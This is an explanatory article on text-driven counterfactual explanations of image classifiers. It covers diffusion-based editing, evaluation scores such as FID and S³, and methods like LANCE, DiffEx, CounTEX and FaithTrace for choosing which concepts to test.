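# Text-driven counterfactual explanations of image classifiers: how to make them and how to judge them

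## What a text-driven counterfactual explanation is and what it is made with

An image classifier is a model that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat", "smiling" or "stop". A counterfactual explanation of one of its decisions is a changed version of the picture, as close to the original as possible, that the classifier labels differently. Comparing the two pictures helps show what the label depended on. Developers use these comparisons to look for faults, such as a classifier that relies on the background instead of the object. They can also help the person affected by a decision. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) gives the example of a photo booth that rejects a customer's ID picture, where a counterfactual would show what to fix.

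Researchers have developed text-driven counterfactual explanations since about 2022. A person or a language model describes a change in words, such as "remove the car", and a text-to-image model (one that generates pictures from written descriptions) makes that change to the real photograph.

*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from driving. A street photograph shows a car blocking the way, and the classifier has to choose between "Stop" and "Move". An image generator first erased the car. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text), changed its label to "Move" after that one edit, as did human judges. DenseNet-121, a conventional image network trained for the task, still returned "Stop". Its label changed only after six edits, by which time the generator had also removed the pavement on the left and a building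 on the right and had added a halo.

The one-edit result shows that the car mattered. The six-edit result is harder to interpret, because DenseNet may depend on parts of the scene that no driver would attend to, or six rounds of repainting may have damaged the picture enough to change the label. The method's value depends on whether its edits reveal what the classifier relies on or only flaws the image generator introduces.

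### The objective, and why raw pixels defeat it

The usual formal starting point comes from outside computer vision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, were looking for explanations that a lay person could use without understanding the model. Their standard example is a loan: the bank refused you on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted you on £45,000. To find such statements automatically, they keep the trained model $f$ fixed and search for a new input $x'$ that solves

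$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y'$ the wanted output and $d$ a measure of distance. The first term is large when the model's output is far from $y'$, and the second grows as $x'$ moves away from $x$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much reaching the wanted output matters relative to staying close to $x$. In practice they solve for $x'$, raise $\lambda$ and solve again until the output is close enough to $y'$. Later work on images keeps both terms but weights them differently. For example, Jeanneret and his co-authors put the weight on the distance term, and Schrodi, Farid and colleagues, in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, put one on each term.

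The choice of $d$ strongly affects the result. Wachter et al. trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes to these inputs that would bring a given student's prediction to the average. With plain squared distance, and with race held to its two permitted values, the search changed one student's grade average from 3.7 to −1.6, which satisfies the objective but is impossible for a real student. After they rescaled each variable by its spread in the data, the proposed grade average was a sensible 3.5.

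Images make this trouble much worse because they have so many variables to move. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels holds 196,608 numbers. If a classifier's score were a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights $w_i$, shifting each number by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score would raise it by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. That total grows with the number of pixels, even though no single pixel value moves by more than $\varepsilon$. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but many of them show the same sensitivity, and an optimiser that works on raw pixels finds it quickly. The result is an adversarial example, a picture that looks identical to the original but that the classifier labels differently.

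An adversarial example meets the definition of a counterfactual but explains nothing, because nobody can see what changed. Wachter and colleagues recognised this problem at the outset, describing one well-known attack as "a counterfactual by a different name". They suggested that such pictures lie slightly outside the "space of real-images", and concluded that counterfactuals for photographs would have to wait for a better way of characterising that space.

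*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) describes two ways round the obstacle. The first is to explain only classifiers trained to resist adversarial noise, whose labels change only when something visible changes. But an explanation method should work on the classifier one already has, and Jeanneret and colleagues note that this training tends to reduce accuracy. The second is to search only among the outputs of a generative model. A generator trained on photographs mostly produces images that resemble photographs, so the search has little room for invisible noise. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) formulate this second approach as minimising the distance, provided that the label flips and the new image stays on the "data manifold", the set of images that could plausibly occur.

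This only partly solves the problem. Bender and colleagues point out that a classifier's output also has erratic local variations among realistic images, so a search can still cross the decision boundary at a point that isn't representative of the classifier's general behavior. The generator also adds its own knowledge. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) objected to an earlier method because a generator with built-in class information "might introduce a bias", and information about the class should ideally come only from the classifier. The same concern applies to text-to-image models, which contain a great deal of information about classes.

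### How a text-to-image model works

Nearly all the recent methods use diffusion models, which took their now standard form in Ho, Jain and Abbeel's *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). Training starts by spoiling pictures. Take an image $x$, draw random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mix the two:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The constant $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ runs from 1 to $T$. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.99$ the mixture contains the image at 0.995 of its strength and noise at 0.1. At 0.5 the two have equal weight, and towards the end only noise remains. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the spoiled image, the step number and, in a text-to-image model, a caption $C$. Its task is to guess the noise, and training minimises the squared error of the guess:

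$$\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,C)\big\|^2$$

Subtracting the guessed noise from a noisy image and rescaling what is left gives an estimate of the clean image. To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise, guesses the noise in it, removes a little, usually adds a small amount of fresh noise, and repeats until $t=0$. To edit an existing photograph, the program can add only enough noise to hide the details while keeping the broad structure of the scene. The denoising steps then redraw the rest.

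Doing this on full-size pixels is slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the process into the compressed code of an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the encoder shrinks an image to a small array of numbers and the decoder restores it. Noising and denoising take place on the small array, and the decoder turns the final array into a picture. They also added cross-attention layers, which let each region of the developing image draw on the words of the caption. Stable Diffusion, the openly available model behind many of the methods in this field, is of this type. Compression has another advantage for counterfactuals. According to Schrodi and colleagues, a search in the compressed code concentrates more on the image's content and less on pixel-level detail, where adversarial noise occurs.

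The first versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP to turn the caption into numbers that the network can process. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million images with their accompanying text. Training pulls each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. As a result, photographs of dogs and the words "a photo of a dog" end up near each other in a shared space. CLIP can therefore classify an image without further training by comparing it with the written names of the candidate classes. In this literature, CLIP encodes the prompt for the generator, serves as a measuring tool, and is sometimes the classifier being explained.

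A diffusion model that merely receives a caption often follows it loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a way to tighten the match. During training the caption is sometimes empty, so that one network learns to denoise both with and without a description. At each step of generation the network then makes two guesses, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

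$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,C)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)$$

With $w=0$, this is the ordinary captioned guess. Larger values push the image further in the direction that distinguishes "a street with no cars" from a street in general. Some papers, including *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), write the same rule with a scale $s=1+w$, so their values are one higher than $w$ for the same setting. A high weight makes the images match the prompt more closely but vary less.

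In an edit, a larger weight $w$ also moves the image further from the original. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, tested several weights on 1,000 photographs of faces, trying to flip the output of a smile classifier. (Their formula replaces the empty caption with a description of the original class.) With noising fixed at 30 steps, raising $w$ from 3 to 5 increased the share of successful flips from 62.1% to 80.8%, while the similarity of the edited face to the original fell from 0.81 to 0.73.

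Classifier-free guidance removes the need for an auxiliary classifier. Before Ho and Salimans introduced it, developers steered a diffusion model by training a separate classifier and adding its gradient at every step, a technique called classifier guidance. This older technique suits counterfactual methods because the classifier being explained can replace the auxiliary one, and *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) still presents both kinds of guidance as typical in the field. *Generative Models* (2026) offers a reason why classifier-free guidance produces better images: a classifier can ignore most of an image and still get the label right, whereas a generator has to model all of it. Ignoring so much of the image also makes a classifier vulnerable to adversarial noise.

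### What large text-to-image models changed

Before these models arrived, training the generator was usually the most demanding part. Explaining a classifier of faces first required training a generator on faces, and explaining a classifier of street scenes required training another on street scenes. For driving pictures, *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (ACE) trained a diffusion model on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a large collection of road scenes. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (TIME) keeps Stable Diffusion as it is and learns only a few new word vectors. In its comparison, this takes hours, while four earlier methods each need days of training. *V-CECE* requires no training.

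Dropping the dataset-specific generator saves time and also helps when the classifier's data is private or too scarce to train a generator on. Schrodi and colleagues used one text-conditional model to explain classifiers of ImageNet objects, faces, pets and flowers, limited only by what the model can draw. Spanos and colleagues argue that a generator trained on the classifier's own dataset could learn the same statistical quirks and produce edits that suit the classifier a little too well, while a frozen outside model at least carries the same bias into every experiment. That seems right, but the outside model is still biased. On ImageNet, Schrodi and colleagues also got better pictures from a generator trained on ImageNet than from the general text-conditional one.

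The larger change is that edits can now be requested in an open vocabulary. A generator trained on faces offers directions of variation that somebody must interpret afterwards, whereas a text-to-image model accepts a description of the desired change. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) gives examples of plainly worded requests. In one, a vision-language model dates a street photograph to the 1950s and cites the cars, and the edit instruction is to replace them with rounded cars from the late 1990s. In another, the model calls a cat a domestic shorthair because of its coat, and the instruction is to give it Siamese markings. Each of these is a concept edit, a change that can be named in words. The name also serves as a hypothesis about the decision. If the cars were the reason for the model's answer, replacing them should change it.

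Some methods that use a text-to-image model guide the image with text that doesn't state the explanation. TIME learns word vectors that don't correspond to any dictionary words. In Schrodi and colleagues' method, the prompt names the target class ("rose"), and the viewer has to work out what changed.

### The steps, and the choice of access

The method starts with a list of candidate edits, which can come from a captioning model, a language model, a set of object labels or a person. An editor, meaning the generative model and its editing procedure, then makes one edit to the photograph. The classifier labels the result, and if the label has not flipped, the method tries another edit or adds one to those already made. Researchers still need to check a flip, because the editor may have changed more than the instruction named, as it did when it altered the pavement and the building in the DenseNet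 example. One image cannot establish a general pattern, so researchers repeat the procedure over many images and count which edits flip the label most often. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on road scenes, Spanos and colleagues found that changing the label from "Stop" to "Move" most commonly involved removing cars, poles, streetlights and people.

The main design decision is how much access to the classifier a method requires. Gradient-based or "white-box" methods, such as DiME, ACE and DVCE, use the classifier's weights to compute which way to change each pixel, or each number in the compressed code, to make the wanted label more likely. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, so they can explain commercial models behind an interface. They also suit settings such as medicine, where gradients might leak private data. They can be faster too. In the TIME paper's own measurements, TIME, a black-box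 method, took 45 seconds per explanation, compared with 62 for ACE and 163 for DiME.

A black-box method can't use the classifier's gradients to choose how to edit an image. Following a gradient leads almost directly to an edit that flips the prediction, though not necessarily one that a person can understand. Without gradients, the method has to propose an edit and test whether the prediction flips. If it doesn't, it can be hard to tell whether the concept was irrelevant or the image editor drew it badly.

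### The scores and what each one favours

*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) lists four properties a counterfactual should have: validity (the label flips), realism, proximity to the original, and sparsity (few things change). Researchers have developed separate measures for each property.

Validity is the simplest criterion. The success rate, also called flip rate, measures it as the share of input images for which the method produces the wanted label. This rate does not depend on how the method changed the label, so invisible adversarial noise would score close to 100%.

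For realism, most papers report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It passes the original and edited images through a standard recognition network, summarises each set's features by their mean and covariance, and measures the distance between the two summaries. A lower FID is better. FID was made for judging images generated from scratch, and it has a serious flaw when used on edited images, because a method can lower it by leaving most pixels unchanged. ACE, for example, ends with a step that restores the original pixels outside the changed region. On smile edits to faces, one version of ACE has an FID of 3.21 with that step and 26.1 without it. Jeanneret and colleagues proposed sFID to remove this advantage. It compares edited images from one half of the dataset with original images from the other half, and gives the same version of ACE 20.2 with the step and 36.8 without it. FID also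 depends on the number of images and usually covers only the edits that flip the classifier's prediction, so it can't be used to compare methods with very different success rates. CMMD uses CLIP's features instead of the recognition network's, and compares how similar images are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. Spanos and colleagues regard it as more robust than FID.

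Closeness should be measured by something that tracks content better than pixel differences do. Face similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors that a face-recognition network assigns to the two pictures, so a value near 1 suggests the same person. S³, short for SimSiam similarity, does this for pictures of any kind, with vectors from SimSiam, a network trained without labels. Its inventors count a higher S³ as better. Schrodi and colleagues count a lower one as better, because in their results S³ had a strong negative correlation with the flip rate (a rank correlation of −0.83) and because a drop in S³ means that the content of the picture changed, which is what an explanation is for. Both readings have some merit, but both fail at the extremes, since an untouched photograph has a perfect S³, an unrelated replacement would have a very low one, and neither explains anything.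 It is probably safest to treat S³ as a measure of how much of the content a flip preserves and to compare it only between methods that flip about equally often.

COUT changes the original picture into the edited one in stages and records the classifier's probability for the wanted class at each stage. A high value means that the probability rose early, after only a small part of the change, so COUT favours edits concentrated on what the classifier responds to. The number of edits is the simplest measure of sparsity, but it can be counted only for methods that work in separate, nameable steps.

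The papers on TIME and *V-CECE* report these results for road scenes from BDD100K. STEEX is an older gradient-based method built on a different kind of generator. Both *V-CECE* rows use the same edit ordering.

| Method | Classifier | Access | Success rate (%) | FID | S³ | COUT | Mean edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEEX | DenseNet | gradients | 99.5 | 58.8 | – | – | – |
| DiME | DenseNet | gradients | 90.5 | 7.94 | 0.946 | 0.244 | – |
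| ACE (ℓ1) | DenseNet | gradients | 99.9 | 1.02 | 0.997 | 0.745 | – |
| TIME | DenseNet | black-box | 81.8 | 51.5 | 0.765 | 0.149 | – |
| V-CECE | DenseNet | black-box | 84.8 | 81.9 | 0.617 | – | 5.23 |
| V-CECE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | black-box | 98.1 | 42.8 | 0.797 | – | 2.44 |

ACE has the best of these scores throughout. But its S³ of 0.997 means that the edited scene is almost identical to the original. Jeanneret and colleagues, who invented ACE, observe that it mostly makes small changes to road scenes, such as changing the red lights. They say these changes are not inaccurate, but are too constrained to reveal much else. TIME has the opposite weakness and alters most of the scene.

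The two *V-CECE* rows use the same generator, but the FID nearly doubles when the classifier is DenseNet. The procedure stops at the first flip, so images go through more rounds of repainting, and look worse, when the classifier's prediction is harder to flip. In this setting, the realism score partly measures how hard the classifier is to flip.

A counterfactual can score well but explain the classifier poorly, or the reverse. Bender and colleagues argue that a poor-looking counterfactual that clearly shows which feature the classifier uses is worth more than a good-looking one that does not. FID would rank the good-looking one higher.

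### Two aims that share one set of tools

People edit images to probe classifiers for two purposes. One is to find what a classifier's decision depends on. The edit changes something that ought to matter, such as the car in the road, and the method succeeds if the label flips. The other is to test whether the label stays the same under changes that ought not to matter, such as a different season or a different colour of building. In that case, a flip counts as a failure of the classifier.

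*TIME* insists on the distinction. Other researchers were using text-to-image models at the time to create unusual test images, and *TIME* objects that this shows gaps in a dataset more than what a classifier has learned. It notes that a classifier will normally get a dog with glasses wrong if it never trained on dogs with glasses. The objection is fair against treating every such error as evidence of what the classifier has learned, but someone about to deploy the classifier would still want to know about the error. Some findings also serve both purposes. In the *V-CECE* experiments, Claude 3 Haiku, an earlier and smaller model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, associated roadside vegetation with "Stop", which shows both what its decisions rest on and that something irrelevant can change them.

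Research on fairness made the same distinction earlier. Kusner and colleagues call a decision fair if it would have stayed the same had the person been of another race or sex, whereas Wachter and colleagues look for changes that would alter the decision. Wachter and colleagues also warn that a counterfactual reveals only some of the facts a decision depends on. If the nearest counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision depended on race, but it may have depended on race even if that counterfactual leaves race unchanged. Similarly, if erasing the car from a photograph changes the classifier's output to "Move", the car mattered in that scene, but someone would have to edit the trees to find out whether they mattered too.

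## Choosing the concepts to test with captions and language models

A text-driven method can reveal that a classifier depends on the trees in a street scene only if "trees" is on its list of edits to try. The list cannot include everything, because the editor has to apply each edit to many photographs before its effect is clear. Researchers have taken candidates from three sources, each of which misses different concepts: users, captions of the test images, and language models given a class name or a few example pictures.

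### Lists written by the user

The simplest way to choose the concepts is to have the user list them. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ZOOM, a system that takes a typed list of attributes. For each attribute, ZOOM encodes two phrases with CLIP, such as "a face with eyeglasses" and "a face", and subtracts the second vector from the first to get a direction that represents eyeglasses. A precomputed matrix converts that direction into a change in the settings of StyleGAN2-ADA, an image generator trained on human or animal faces. ZOOM can then apply each attribute's editing direction more or less strongly.

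ZOOM uses the classifier's gradients to find the strength at which an attribute moves the classifier's output furthest from its original answer. Two further terms in the objective preserve the structure of the picture and its true label. Without them, the easiest way to change the output of an eyeglasses classifier would be to remove the glasses. The sensitivity score of attribute $i$ is the average change in the classifier's probability,

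$$h_i=\mathbb{E}_x\big|f(x)-f(\hat x_i)\big|$$

where $x$ is a generated picture and $\hat x_i$ is the same picture with attribute $i$ changed. A cat-or-dog classifier was most sensitive to green eyes and vertical pupils, which few dogs have. An eyeglasses classifier was sensitive to bushy eyebrows, probably because eyebrows and glasses occupy the same part of the face.

To check the scores, Luo and colleagues trained classifiers with planted faults. One was trained to classify age on 10,000 photographs of young people with a fringe and 10,000 of older people without one, but only 100 each of young people without a fringe and older people with one. ZOOM correctly gave the fringe the highest score. This is a good test because the right answer is known in advance, but the fringe was already on the list of attributes. If the user had not thought of it, the chart of scores would have ranked the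 other attributes with no sign that the most important one was missing.

Testing too few attributes can make a classifier appear much more robust than it is. With five attributes (fringe, blond hair, bushy eyebrows, pale skin and pointy nose), ZOOM flipped an age classifier's prediction on 62% of pictures. Adding "beard" raised this to 72%, "smiling" to 87% and "lipstick" to 91%. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their users need domain knowledge. Few people could list the features of a retinal scan as easily as those of a face.

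### Captions rewritten by a language model

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra et al., 2023) takes its candidate concepts from the photograph itself. BLIP-2, a captioning model, describes the image in at least 20 words. A language model changes one thing in the caption, and an image editor changes the photograph to match. The classifier then labels the edited photograph, and the drop in its accuracy over many such photographs measures its sensitivity to the changes.

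For the rewriting, Prabhu and colleagues first had GPT-3.5 turbo, a general-purpose language model, produce about 600 examples of edited captions. They then fine-tuned a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, on these examples. It makes five types of change, which they illustrate with a hockey puck on a wooden table:

- **Subject:** the puck becomes a basketball.
- **Object:** the wooden table becomes a marble one.
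- **Adjective:** the puck becomes a "rustic" puck.
- **Domain:** the photograph becomes a painting.
- **Background:** the scene moves to a busy arena or into a thunderstorm.

In a manual check of 500 rewritten captions, the model had made the requested type of change in 89% of them. It did worst on adjectives (82%) and objects (84%), mostly because it picked out the wrong word in the sentence.

Some of these edits would spoil the test because the classifier would be right to change its prediction. For example, if the photograph's true label is "hockey puck", a classifier would be right to no longer find a puck after the first edit. A filter therefore discards edits that are too close in meaning to the name of the true class. Stable Diffusion 1.4 then edits the photograph, using null-text inversion and prompt-to-prompt to help preserve the rest of it. A second filter removes pictures that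 do not match the change in the caption.

The test used Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes for which trained classifiers are known to lean heavily on context, with 50 images per class. LANCE added 781 edited images. Prabhu and colleagues also built two comparison sets. One contains the original photographs passed through the editor with their captions unchanged, which shows how much damage the repainting does by itself. The other replaces a random word in the caption instead of making one of the five planned changes. These are the 2023 results, as the percentage of images for which the classifier's first guess was right:

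| Test set | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.86 | 85.42 | 85.42 | 56.25 |
| Reconstructed, caption unchanged | 79.86 | 85.42 | 85.24 | 55.90 |
| Random word changed | 78.81 | 81.91 | 85.79 | 50.13 |
| LANCE edits | 74.01 | 79.00 | 81.18 | 48.27 |

The reconstructions, the most useful control here, lowered no classifier's accuracy by more than 0.4 points, so passing a photograph through the editor does not by itself explain the drops of 4 to 8 points in the last row. The comparison with random words is less clear. LANCE edits reduced first-guess accuracy more than random words did for all four classifiers, but the difference mostly disappears when the right label only has to be among the first five guesses. By that measure, ResNet-50 lost 3.6 points on random words and 2.9 on LANCE edits, and CLIP also did slightly worse on random words.

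Prabhu and colleagues asked 15 people to rate 50 of the edited images. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average ratings were 4.2 for realism, 4.5 for making only relevant changes and 3.7 for carrying out the edit. The raters judged the original label still plausible in 95% of cases, but the remaining 5% is large compared with the drops in accuracy. If a classifier would normally get 80% of that 5% right, the wrong labels could lower its accuracy by up to 4 points, and ResNet-50 lost 5.8 points in all. One such edit turned a typewriter into a stapler in a photograph labelled "space bar". Prabhu and colleagues accept that these failures can confound the result but consider them too rare to matter much. With drops this small, it would have been worth checking the labels on all 781 images by hand.

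The mix of classes may also have contributed. LANCE produced more edited images for some classes than for others. "Swimming cap" was among the classes with the most, and its edited images were among the hardest for every classifier. This class therefore has more weight in the average over the edited set than in the average over the originals. Comparing edited and original images within each class would remove the problem.

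Prabhu and colleagues compared types of edit by measuring how much each one changed the classifier's confidence in the true label, in either direction. Background changes had the largest effect, followed by changes of domain. Background edits also received the lowest rating for success, 3.3 out of 5, because the editor sometimes altered the wrong region, and they usually repaint more of the picture. Their larger effect may therefore be due partly to the editor as well as to the classifiers.

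The most informative results concern single classes. Prabhu and colleagues grouped similar word changes and looked for the groups that changed the classifier's confidence most. ResNet-50's confidence in "howler monkey" depended on the colour of the background, and its confidence in "seat belt" on the type of vehicle. It classified a photograph of huskies pulling a sled as "dog sled", but no longer did so when the editor turned the huskies into schnauzers. The language model supplied the breed, given a caption that mentioned the dogs. A user listing attributes to test a sled detector would be unlikely to include "schnauzer".

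### A hierarchy of attributes

LANCE generates a new set of candidates for each photograph. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) instead makes one list for a whole domain, such as faces or birds, and searches it for the attributes that matter most to a classifier. Its method, DiffEx, gives a vision-language model a few images from the domain, a description of the task and examples of the desired output. The model returns a tree of attributes. "Mouth features" might branch into "beard" and "moustache", and "beard" into "goatee" and "Balbo beard".

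DiffEx scores an attribute $s$ by adding it to $N$ sample images and averaging the classifier's output for the class of interest:

$$f(s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}C\big(g(x_i,s)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the editor (LEDITS++ with Stable Diffusion XL) and $C$ is the classifier's score. The search first scores the broad groups at the top of the tree. It keeps the best $B$ of those that pass a threshold, then scores their branches. It keeps a branch only if that branch scores higher than its parent. The search repeats these steps until no branches are left, then returns the combination with the highest score.

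This is a form of beam search, and it reduces the amount of editing. If the tree has 10 groups of 10 attributes each, scoring every group and every attribute takes 110 rounds of editing, and the 100 attributes also form 4,950 possible pairs. With $B=3$, the search scores the 10 groups and then the 30 attributes in the three groups it keeps, for a total of 40 rounds.

To reduce the number of tests, the search skips any attribute whose parent scored badly. In Kazimi and colleagues' examples, adding a hairband or changing the lip colour alone hardly changed an age classifier's output, but doing both made the person seem markedly younger. The search could discard both attributes before trying them together. Averaging also makes an attribute look irrelevant if it raises the score in half the images and lowers it in the other half. The absolute differences that ZOOM and LANCE use would reveal such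 an attribute.

Many of the findings are plausible. Make-up and fuller lips made faces look younger to the age classifier, while eyeglasses and facial hair made them look older, and a Balbo beard had more effect than a full beard. A collar made an animal more likely to be labelled a dog, perhaps because collars were more common on dogs in the training photographs. A tractor or a dirt road made a place look more rural. DiffEx needs only the classifier's scores for these tests, so it is a black-box method.

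Kazimi and colleagues argue that DiffEx finds a richer set of attributes than StylEx, an earlier method that trains a new generator for each classifier and leaves a person to name what the generator varies. For retinal scans, they list ten attributes for DiffEx and four for StylEx. But the ten include "glaucoma" and "cataract", which are diagnoses. These entries don't make the longer list better, because if the editor adds a disease to a scan and the classifier's disease score rises, a doctor still does not know which visible sign the classifier responded to.

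The DiffEx user study has a similar problem. Thirty-five people looked at edited pictures of birds and chose which of four attributes explained the change. They were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with Grad-CAM, which lays a heat map over the picture. But the participants who saw DiffEx's output also saw the attribute's name. The result shows that a label helps people recognise an edit, which is an advantage of working with words, but not that the attribute mattered to the classifier. In a separate study, 50 people rated how well the edits avoided unrelated changes, and gave about 3.2 out of 5 for both birds and faces, so some of the effects that DiffEx assigns to a named attribute may come from something else in the picture.

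A fixed tree also cannot adapt to test results. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), an agent has tools for scoring real images, generating new ones and editing existing ones from written instructions. It can test a hypothesis by comparing the classifier's confidence before and after an edit. An agent like this can choose its next edit based on the last result. For example, if collars affect the classifier's confidence, it can try leads and harnesses next. A knowledge graph, which is a network of linked concepts, can also set the order of the edits, as in *V-CECE*.

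### Ranking candidates without drawing them

A method that can read the classifier's internal features can rank hundreds of concepts without generating any images. CLIP's shared space for images and words makes this possible, but the classifier has its own feature space, which doesn't include words.

Kim, Oh and colleagues, in *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, published a way round this in 2023 under the name CounTEX. They split the classifier into its lower layers, which turn an image into a feature vector, and its final layer, which turns the vector into a label. One small network, $g_{\text{proj}}$, learns to translate the classifier's feature vectors into CLIP's space, and another, $g_{\text{inv}}$, learns to translate them back. Their training needs images but no labels. A concept such as "striped" becomes the difference between CLIP's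 vectors for "a photo of striped object" and "a photo of object". The method then computes

$$f_{\text{top}}\Big(g_{\text{inv}}\big(g_{\text{proj}}(f_{\text{bottom}}(x))+w\cdot V\big)\Big)$$

where $V$ contains the directions of all the concepts and $w$ the amount of each to add. An optimiser adjusts $w$ until the classifier's label becomes the target class, with penalties for moving far from the original image and for using many concepts. This is the objective of Wachter and colleagues again, with words in place of pixels. The final weights are the explanation. A large positive weight means that adding the concept would help change the label, and a large negative one that removing it would.

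Earlier methods learned each concept from example pictures, and Kim and colleagues show why this was unreliable. Two random samples of 30 pictures for "stripe" gave directions with a cosine similarity of only 0.73. Most example pictures for "green" also contained grass. One of these methods gave a large weight to grass when explaining why a classifier had labelled a green apple "Granny Smith" and not "strawberry", although the apple picture contained no grass. CounTEX gave the largest weight to "green".

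Its translation between the two spaces is only approximate, so it could lose some of what the classifier responds to. On images outside the networks' training data, each network's error was about 30% to 46% of the typical distance between two pictures of the same class.

Kim and colleagues compared CounTEX with the earlier method on two datasets that list the attributes of each animal or bird class. They checked whether concepts belonging only to the target class received higher weights than concepts belonging only to the original class. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. CounTEX scored between 0.73 and 0.81, and the earlier method between 0.58 and 0.71. However, these attribute lists describe the animals, not the classifier. If a classifier had learned to recognise zebras by something other than their stripes, an explanation that correctly reported this would score lower.

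One of Kim and colleagues' examples avoids the problem because they followed the ranking with an edit. A classifier had labelled a hippopotamus as a rhinoceros. CounTEX gave "water" the highest weight among the concepts to add and "field" the highest among those to remove. They then used a text-guided editor to replace the background with water while preserving the animal, and the label changed to "hippopotamus". In the training pictures, most of the rhinoceroses stood in fields and many of the hippopotamuses were in water. This is a single image, but the edit could have shown that the ranking was wrong.

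A more recent method, FaithTrace, gives every candidate text its own score. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, start from a complaint about earlier methods that choose the text most similar to the image in CLIP's space. Such a text describes what the picture shows, and the classifier may have ignored it. For a picture of a brambling, a kind of finch, two earlier methods offered "feeding on ground" and "birdseed". FaithTrace asks how the classifier's score for the class would change if its features moved a little towards the text:

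$$I_c(t)\;\propto\;\nabla_z\,g_c(z)\cdot\hat v_t$$

The vector $z$ holds the classifier's features for the image, $g_c(z)$ is its raw score for class $c$, and $\hat v_t$ is the unit-length direction that increases the similarity of $z$ to text $t$ fastest. For example, suppose a classifier has only two features and its score has the gradient $(3, 1)$. A text with the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ gets $3\times0.6+1\times0.8=2.6$, so moving towards it raises the score. A text with the direction $(-0.8, 0.6)$ gets $-1.8$, so moving towards it lowers the score. For the brambling, the text that ranked highest was "orange mottled plumage".

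The candidates for each prediction come from a bank of 130 texts. GPT-3.5 turbo writes 100 of them from the class name alone, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, writes the other 30 from the image. As a baseline, Yamauchi and colleagues tested texts chosen at random from this bank. For ResNet-50, 85.5% of these texts had a negative score, meaning that moving towards them lowered the score of the class they were supposed to support. This experiment doesn't show whether most of what a language model suggests about a class has little to do with how the classifier recognises it, or whether the translation into the classifier's features distorts many of the texts. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat a language model's suggestions as an explanation before testing them.

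FaithTrace chose a text with a negative score in 3.6% of cases, against 25.4% for the better of the two earlier methods. This comparison is circular, because all the methods choose from the same bank and FaithTrace chooses the text with the highest score, so no other method could do better. A second measure moves the features by larger steps in both directions and records the change in the classifier's confidence. FaithTrace also does best on this measure, which is stronger evidence because a direction that works for a tiny step could fail for a large one. But the measure still uses the same directions in the same feature space.

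The score is probably most useful for finding concepts to test. When a classifier labelled a jay as a little blue heron, the earlier methods returned "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", both with slightly negative scores. FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat", which is where most of the herons in the training pictures stand. The next step would be to replace the background of the jay's picture and see whether the label changes, as Kim and colleagues did with the hippopotamus. The label may stay the same even if the concept has a strong influence in feature space, because a real change to the picture may not move the features in the direction that the text implies.

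### Whether failure on an unusual picture explains anything

If Jeanneret and colleagues' objection about the dog with glasses is right, the schnauzer error would reveal only a gap in the training pictures. They also object that such methods need a fine-tuned language model or a separate optimisation for each inversion, and LANCE needs both. These requirements are less of a burden now that a general-purpose language model can rewrite captions without fine-tuning, but the objection about what the error shows still stands.

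There is little dispute about the cause of the error. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that few schnauzers pulled sleds in the training data. But the sled is still in the picture, and a classifier that recognised dog sleds by the sled and harness would have no trouble with an unusual breed. The gap in the data explains how the classifier came to depend on the dogs' appearance, but the dependence is still real, and it is the sort of fact that a counterfactual explanation is supposed to reveal. Jeanneret and colleagues describe debugging as a search for biases that should have played no part in the decision, and dog breed is a good example.

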